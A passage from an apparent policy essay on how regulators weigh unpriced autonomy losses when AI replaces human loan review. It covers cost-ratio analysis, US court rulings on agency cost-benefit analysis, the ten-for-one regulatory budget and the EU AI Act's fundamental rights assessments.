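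Some firms already limit their own releases. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before releasing it more widely. More than 50 financial regulators run sandboxes, which let firms test products on a limited number of customers under supervision. A sandbox usually lasts six months, according to a World Bank study that Kaivanto quotes. That is long enough to find out whether applicants understand how to contest a refusal, but too short to see whether loan officers are losing the skill to assess refusals themselves.

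### The cost of each kind of mistake

Industry groups have proposed an innovation principle as a counterweight to precaution. Since 2013, one European group has asked EU institutions to fully assess and address how their proposals affect innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, goes further and argues that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of super-strong precaution. A regulator who followed the foundation's argument would ignore the loss of a skill until somebody proved it, and by then the people who could teach the skill might have retired.

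He argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because each draws attention to the cost of one kind of mistake. A regulator can wrongly block a harmless tool or wrongly allow a harmful one. It should compare the two expected costs:

Cost ratio = (chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

In the two-period example, wrongly blocking the tool forgoes gains of 200, and wrongly allowing it leaves society 300 worse off. The ratio is (0.7 × 200) ÷ (0.3 × 300), or about 1.56. If no study could tell a harmful tool from a harmless one, the regulator should allow the tool if the ratio is above 1 and block it if the ratio is below 1. It should therefore allow this tool, which matches the earlier result for a regulator that learns nothing by waiting.

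When studies can distinguish a harmful tool from a harmless one, the ratio also shows how strong the evidence has to be. The regulator should block this tool if a study's result is more than 1.56 times as likely for a harmful tool as for a harmless one. Suppose officers' scores fall by an amount that is twice as likely if the tool damages skill as if it doesn't. The chance of harm then rises from 30 to 46 percent, and the expected value of allowing the tool falls from 50 to about −31, which justifies a restriction even though the study hasn't proved harm beyond reasonable doubt.

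Kaivanto compares the possible decisions to traffic lights. A very low ratio justifies blocking the tool at once (red), a very high one justifies allowing it at once (green), and in between the regulator should wait and monitor (amber). The better the science, the more regulators gain by waiting. If the public doesn't trust the science, people act as though they could learn nothing from it, and each group demands red or green according to its own view of the possible losses. He thinks sandboxes suit the amber zone for particular applications, but not for the general-purpose models behind them.

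The method still requires a figure for the harm, and if an analyst enters an unquantified loss of autonomy as zero, the result will always favor approval. But the method also forces each side to describe the mistake it would rather not discuss. A consumer group has to say what borrowers lose if a safe model stays off the market, and a lender has to say what happens if its model turns out to be harmful and nobody can remove it.

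### Delaying the tool or delaying the rule

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to the rules themselves. They treat regulation as an investment with real options, meaning that the government can later choose to delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule. Because AI might do enormous harm, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution but keep monitoring the effects and be willing to reopen their decisions.

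Others draw a different conclusion from the value of flexibility. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that regulators also hold an option, because they can keep their authority in reserve until they have new information. *Radical Optionality* proposes avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate competently. This is more demanding than simply postponing a rule, because officials would have to use the time to gather information and acquire powers.

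Since both sides can appeal to the value of waiting, a regulator has to ask which decision would be harder to undo. A rule that makes lenders spend $500 million on new software is partly irreversible, because repealing it won't return the money. That is a good reason to test it first. A rule that makes lenders keep their current loan officers costs only the officers' wages, and lenders can automate the work when the rule expires.

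Suppose such a rule costs $120 million a year for three years, or $360 million in total, and rebuilding the review departments after lenders closed them would cost $900 million. Leaving aside discounting and the value of the reviews themselves, keeping the officers is cheaper if the chance of wanting them back is above 40 percent. That threshold would be lower if applicants also had to go without reviews for two years while lenders hired and trained new staff.

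## Rules, records and courts that make agencies count unpriced losses

Officials who know how to run a breakeven analysis or a trial can still leave autonomy out of a decision unless someone can make them explain the omission. In the United States, that person is often a federal judge.

### The tracking of charter boats

In 2020 the US Department of Commerce ordered owners of charter boats used for fishing and sightseeing in the Gulf of Mexico to install a device that would report the boat's position to the government at least once an hour, day and night, even when the owner was using the boat privately. The device cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, so the first year would have taken 13 to 15 percent of a typical owner's net income.

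The owners sued and won in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Elrod (2023) gave three grounds for striking down the tracking requirement.

| Ground | Judges who agreed |
|---|---|
| The fisheries statute did not authorise tracking | Two on the whole argument, three on part of it |
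| The department ignored objections about privacy | Three |
| The department weighed costs and benefits irrationally | Two |

Any one of the three grounds was enough to decide the case, and all three bind later panels of the same court. The first depends on the wording of one fisheries law, and the owners could have won on it even if the department had studied privacy thoroughly. The other two matter more for autonomy because they come from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside "arbitrary" decisions by almost any federal agency.

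At least three people told the department that tracking violated their right to privacy under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. The department replied only that it would keep the data confidential. Under the court's test, an agency must answer any comment that, if correct, would require it to change the rule.

Elrod reasoned that tracking added almost nothing, because owners already had to report their trips and the government's lawyer could not name a single false report. She weighed that small benefit against the price of the device and the loss of privacy. She counted the loss of privacy as a cost by citing the Supreme Court's statement, in the 2015 case on mercury from power plants, that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost".

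That phrase is broad enough to include a loan applicant's loss of control, and the duty to answer comments isn't limited to privacy. But the case offers only limited support for counting autonomy losses. Because tracking brought so little benefit, Elrod could call the privacy loss "massive" without explaining how to compare it with a substantial gain. The court also seriously doubted that the tracking was constitutional, though it did not decide the question. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not private lenders, so a borrower who objects to losing a loan officer can't make the same constitutional argument.

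The boat owners were also challenging a loss that the government had imposed on them, while a group defending the right to human review would more often be challenging a repeal. Courts review repeals under the same Act, and in 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not justified the change. A consumer group could reasonably argue that ending human review is a "disadvantage" that the agency must weigh, but *Mexican Gulf* doesn't settle that point.

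### Courts that demand numbers

In other decisions, courts have faulted agencies for quantifying too little. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that let shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of a company's votes for three years put their director candidates on the company's own ballot.

In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Ginsburg (2011), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the SEC's rule on shareholders' candidates for company boards. The SEC had neither estimated what companies would spend on opposing those candidates nor claimed that an estimate was impossible. It had instead speculated that directors might choose not to fight, even though a business group had told it that recent contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million.

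The SEC's rule was partly about joint control, since it gave shareholders more say over who runs a company. But the SEC had also claimed the rule would improve boards' performance and raise share prices, and Ginsburg found the evidence for that insufficient. He did not consider whether shareholders' control had value of its own. An agency that defends control mainly by its financial results can therefore lose the whole argument if the financial evidence is mixed.

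Guynn (2013), in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that the court examined the SEC's analysis far more strictly than the usual standard allows. The decision also rests partly on a duty that Ginsburg called "unique" to the SEC, which by law must consider a rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation. The decision is therefore a weaker guide to how courts would treat agencies without such a duty.

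In October 2023 the Fifth Circuit (2023) read the decision narrowly. Business groups had challenged an SEC rule requiring companies to explain why they buy back their own shares, arguing that the agency had to quantify the effects wherever it could. The judges disagreed, because the law told the SEC to "consider" economic effects and did not say how. They still ruled against the agency because the business groups had suggested three ways to quantify the effects, citing databases and existing studies, and the SEC admitted that it had never considered them. The court threw out the rule that December.

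### What agencies learn from these cases

An agency that reads these decisions together will expect to quantify compliance costs but describe autonomy losses in prose. When a firm shows how to estimate a cost, the agency must use the method or explain why not. The agency must also answer a commenter who argues that a rule would reduce people's control, but a few careful paragraphs will usually be enough. This imbalance arises because firms tend to submit methods while commenters concerned about autonomy tend to submit objections, not because the courts require it.

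The cases also give agencies a reason to do less. Almost any new rule that imposes costs gives at least one company grounds to sue, whereas courts are very reluctant to order an agency to write a rule it doesn't want. A cautious official may therefore weaken or drop the right to human review even though no one has shown that it was a bad idea.

Consumer groups can use the 2023 decision too. Suppose an agency proposes to repeal the right and says nobody can quantify the effect on applicants. A group could submit a year of lenders' records showing how many applicants asked for a loan officer and how often the officer changed the result, and explain how to project those figures nationally. If the agency ignored the submission, it would be in much the same position as the SEC.

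Agencies respond to losing in court. SEC staff wrote new guidance on economic analysis in 2012, and later analyses were substantially better at justifying rules, defining baselines and comparing alternatives. But judges seldom examine a cost-benefit analysis in detail, since most lawsuits are decided on procedure or legal authority. They can also review only decisions that someone has the money and legal standing to challenge.

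### What the ten-for-one budget counts

American agencies must also stay within the compliance-cost budget that came with the ten-for-one order of 2025. Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, explained how to count these costs in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*.

When an agency repeals a rule, it may count as savings only the effects that agencies have traditionally treated as costs. Clark gives the example of a safety rule that spares people medical bills. Agencies have usually recorded the avoided bills as a benefit, so an agency that repeals the rule does not subtract the new bills from its savings. Similarly, an agency that repealed a rule protecting loan applicants' control would not subtract their loss of control.

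Some gains to the public do count as savings. If an agency allows a product or activity it used to forbid, its savings include what producers and consumers gain, minus fixed costs. For example, an agency that legalised fully automated mortgages could count lenders' extra profits and borrowers' gains from faster loans.

OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* generally treats costs and savings as permanent and discounts them at 7 percent. Repealing the loan rule, which costs $120 million a year, would therefore earn its agency a credit of about $1.7 billion ($120 million ÷ 0.07), before adjustment to 2024 values. The credit would be the same even if the right to human review was worth $8 to each of 20 million applicants, in which case the repeal would leave society $40 million a year worse off.

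Clark stresses that agencies must still weigh benefits in the ordinary analysis. This protects benefits that have a price, because a repeal that caused large priced losses would look bad in that analysis. It protects autonomy less well, because an unpriced loss may be missing from the totals in both places.

The budget also treats similar losses differently depending on how they come about, though a person who can no longer reach a human being may see no difference. A rule that forces people to deal with a machine, as the Treasury's 2010 rule on electronic payments did for some benefit recipients, imposes a cost. Clark tells agencies to identify such costs even when they have no price, explain why they have none, and ask the public for data. Repealing a rule that let people avoid a machine takes away a benefit, which the budget does not count.

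Without a budget, agencies have little reason to revisit old rules, and small compliance costs can build up unnoticed, just as small losses of control can. But the first year's results show how agencies respond to a target. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions, 5 regulatory ones and $211.8 billion in savings for fiscal year 2025, and its results table has no column for benefits.

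The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 428 of the 646 actions withdrew or changed guidance, policy letters and internal documents rather than regulations. The Treasury claimed 61 percent of the savings but repealed no regulations. Its list is mostly tax notices and declarations that old rulings are obsolete, and some of those rulings concern laws that Congress repealed years ago. It is hard to see who was still spending money to comply with them, and OIRA has not published the calculations for individual actions.

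Any action that lowers costs counts as a repeal, while only significant rules count as new regulation, so the ratio was likely to look impressive. The ratio is different for large rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counts 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory actions among recently completed rules with effects of at least $100 million a year. The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026), a running tally of the year's rules, counts 57 deregulatory and 10 regulatory actions, with savings of $1.1 trillion and costs of $45.7 billion. Neither set includes all the smaller actions that agencies may count towards the ten repeals.

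A rule may also be exempt from the budget if it saves the federal government a lot of money. Another issue of the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* describes a rule for which the health department claimed this exemption, although the rule would create about 18.6 million hours of paperwork and cost $588 million a year. The budget has no similar exemption for rules that protect people's control over decisions.

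Clark tells agencies that their estimated savings from repealing a recent rule should generally not exceed the costs they projected when they adopted it, unless they have credible new evidence. OMB could easily apply the same principle to benefits. An agency would then start from the benefits it claimed at adoption, including those it had not priced, and explain why it had left any out of the new analysis. Posner and Masur imagine a new president who cancels a greenhouse gas rule that his predecessor had justified by its net benefits. If the original analysis was right and nothing has changed, the repeal must do more harm than good.

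Current policy is moving the other way. In October 2025, OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* argued that many executive orders on rulemaking were written to protect particular interests before an agency regulates, without deregulation in mind. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, the memo sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for reviewing repeals that need a factual record and 14 days for some others, which leaves little time to question a missing estimate.

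### Tables that show unpriced effects

A simple remedy is to list unpriced effects in the same table as priced ones and, where possible, to count them. For a repeal of the loan right, the table might look like this:

| Effect of repeal | Number a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that loan officers no longer do | 2 million | $120 million saved |
| Applicants who would have asked for a person and no longer can | 2 million | Not priced |
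| Other applicants who lose the option | 18 million | Not priced |
| Loan officers who get less practice at judging files | 50,000 | Not priced |
| Value at which the repeal breaks even | 20 million applicants | $6 each |

This takes almost no extra work, because the agency needs most of these numbers to estimate the $120 million. The experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that showing the counts could affect decisions.

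Experience with such tables is discouraging, though. The 2003 Circular A-4 already includes a model table with rows for effects that an agency has counted but not priced, and for effects it can only describe. Agencies were using that version when Masur and Posner found 36 major rules with priced costs and no priced benefits. An official can write "improved dignity" in the last row without analyzing the effect any further. The table works only if officials must either enter a number or explain what they would need to know to produce one.

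Requiring a breakeven figure is a stricter version of the same idea. An agency could skew that figure through its choice of whom to count, so it should have to show the total cost, the number of people affected and the value per person together. Consumer groups could then submit evidence that the loan right is worth more than $6 per applicant.

White House guidance imposes these duties, but outsiders generally can't enforce them directly. Bull and Ellig propose amending the Administrative Procedure Act to list the main elements an analysis must contain and to require the best available evidence. If the list included important unpriced effects, a court could send back an assessment that omitted them. But lenders could use the same provision to challenge a rule that protects autonomy, and they can afford more lawsuits than borrowers.

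### Running totals and review triggers

A table for one rule can't show the combined effect of several rules. The regulatory budget, whatever its faults, shows that a government can keep a running total. The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) requires each agency to send OMB its best approximation of the costs or savings from every new or repealed regulation. OMB could also ask for the number of decisions a year for which people gain or lose access to somebody who can change the result.

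In the earlier example, a regulator let lenders automate decisions on credit cards, then car loans, then mortgages. If lenders receive 12 million, 5 million and 3 million of these applications a year, three separate assessments would show smaller and smaller losses. A running total would show the share of applications with a right to review falling from 100 percent to 40, then 15, then zero, so when the regulator considered mortgages, it would see that it was about to abolish the last of the reviews.

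The total needs a fixed starting year, or each new administration could reset it. Agencies would also have to agree on what counts as access to a person, which would take time and invite disputes. The total would miss any loss that no rule caused, such as when a bank automates its decisions because its rivals have, so regulators would need market data too.

A review trigger can deal with some of those losses. The regulator chooses an indicator in advance and commits to reopening a decision if the indicator passes a set level. Suppose it tests loan officers each year with 400 files in which the model's score is deliberately wrong, and they catch 80 percent of the errors in the first year. A trigger at 79 percent would go off by chance in more than a quarter of years when nothing had changed. A trigger at 74 percent would almost never go off by chance, and would still detect a fall to 72 percent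 about 80 percent of the time. The regulator should always set the level relative to the first year's result, so that the baseline doesn't move.

Tests like these are cheap, but officials may not publish the results or act on them. The US government is supposed to publish its agenda of planned regulations twice a year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that the spring 2025 edition came out months late, and that the next two had not appeared by mid-2026, when the government issued a single agenda for the year. A trigger is therefore safer if it has an automatic consequence when officials do nothing. For example, lenders' permission to decide without human review could expire unless the regulator published the test results by a certain date.

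### Independent scrutiny

An outside reviewer can ask for what the agency left out. OIRA does some of this, but it belongs to the White House and also runs the ten-for-one budget, so it struggles to judge repeals neutrally.

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. The board gave the draft assessment of the AI Act a negative opinion in December 2020. Staff revised the draft substantially, and the board approved it in March 2021. The review improved the assessment, but the final version still described the benefits to people's rights only in words. When the Commission later proposed the Digital Omnibus, the board had no full assessment to review.

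Reviewers also tend to check what they know. The chief economist at California's Department of Finance, for example, questioned the forecasts but not the unpriced benefits. A government that wants autonomy losses scrutinized should therefore explicitly require the reviewer to examine them and provide staff who know how. It should also publish the underlying calculations, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center did not have when it examined the $211.8 billion figure.

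Scrutiny delays good rules as well as bad ones. If the right to human review had net benefits of $40 million a year, delaying it by three months would forgo about $10 million. That loss is reasonable if the scrutiny catches a serious error, but too large if the reviewer only checks the document's format.

### Fundamental rights assessments

The remedies described so far apply to officials who write rules. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act instead requires some organisations that use AI to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

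A lender would have to describe how and how often it will use its model, whom the model may affect, and how it could harm them. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the model, what happens if something goes wrong, and how people can complain. It must then report the results to the authority that supervises the market, using a questionnaire from the EU's AI Office.

This duty was originally due to start under the Act on 2 August 2026, but the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. Regulators therefore have hardly any completed assessments to learn from.

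The assessment could help with control over individual decisions, because a lender that has to write down who can overrule its model may discover that nobody can. It would also be fairly cheap. If 400 lenders each spent $20,000 on one, the total would be $8 million, about 7 percent of the yearly cost of human reviews in the loan example. But lenders would only have to describe the risks and their response to them, not give any applicant a loan officer. The assessment would also reveal little about joint control, because each lender assesses only its own use of a model.

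Earlier duties of this kind have often produced little. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit of bias. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Article 27 leaves lenders less room to decide that they are exempt, because it names credit scoring.

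A completed assessment can also be inadequate. South Wales Police carried out the legally required data protection assessment before scanning crowds with facial recognition cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found the assessment deficient because the police had assumed that the scanning did not infringe anyone's right to privacy, and so had not properly assessed the risk. The judges could find that mistake because they had the document. Article 27 does not require a private lender to publish its assessment, so a borrower who suspected the same mistake would first have to get a copy.
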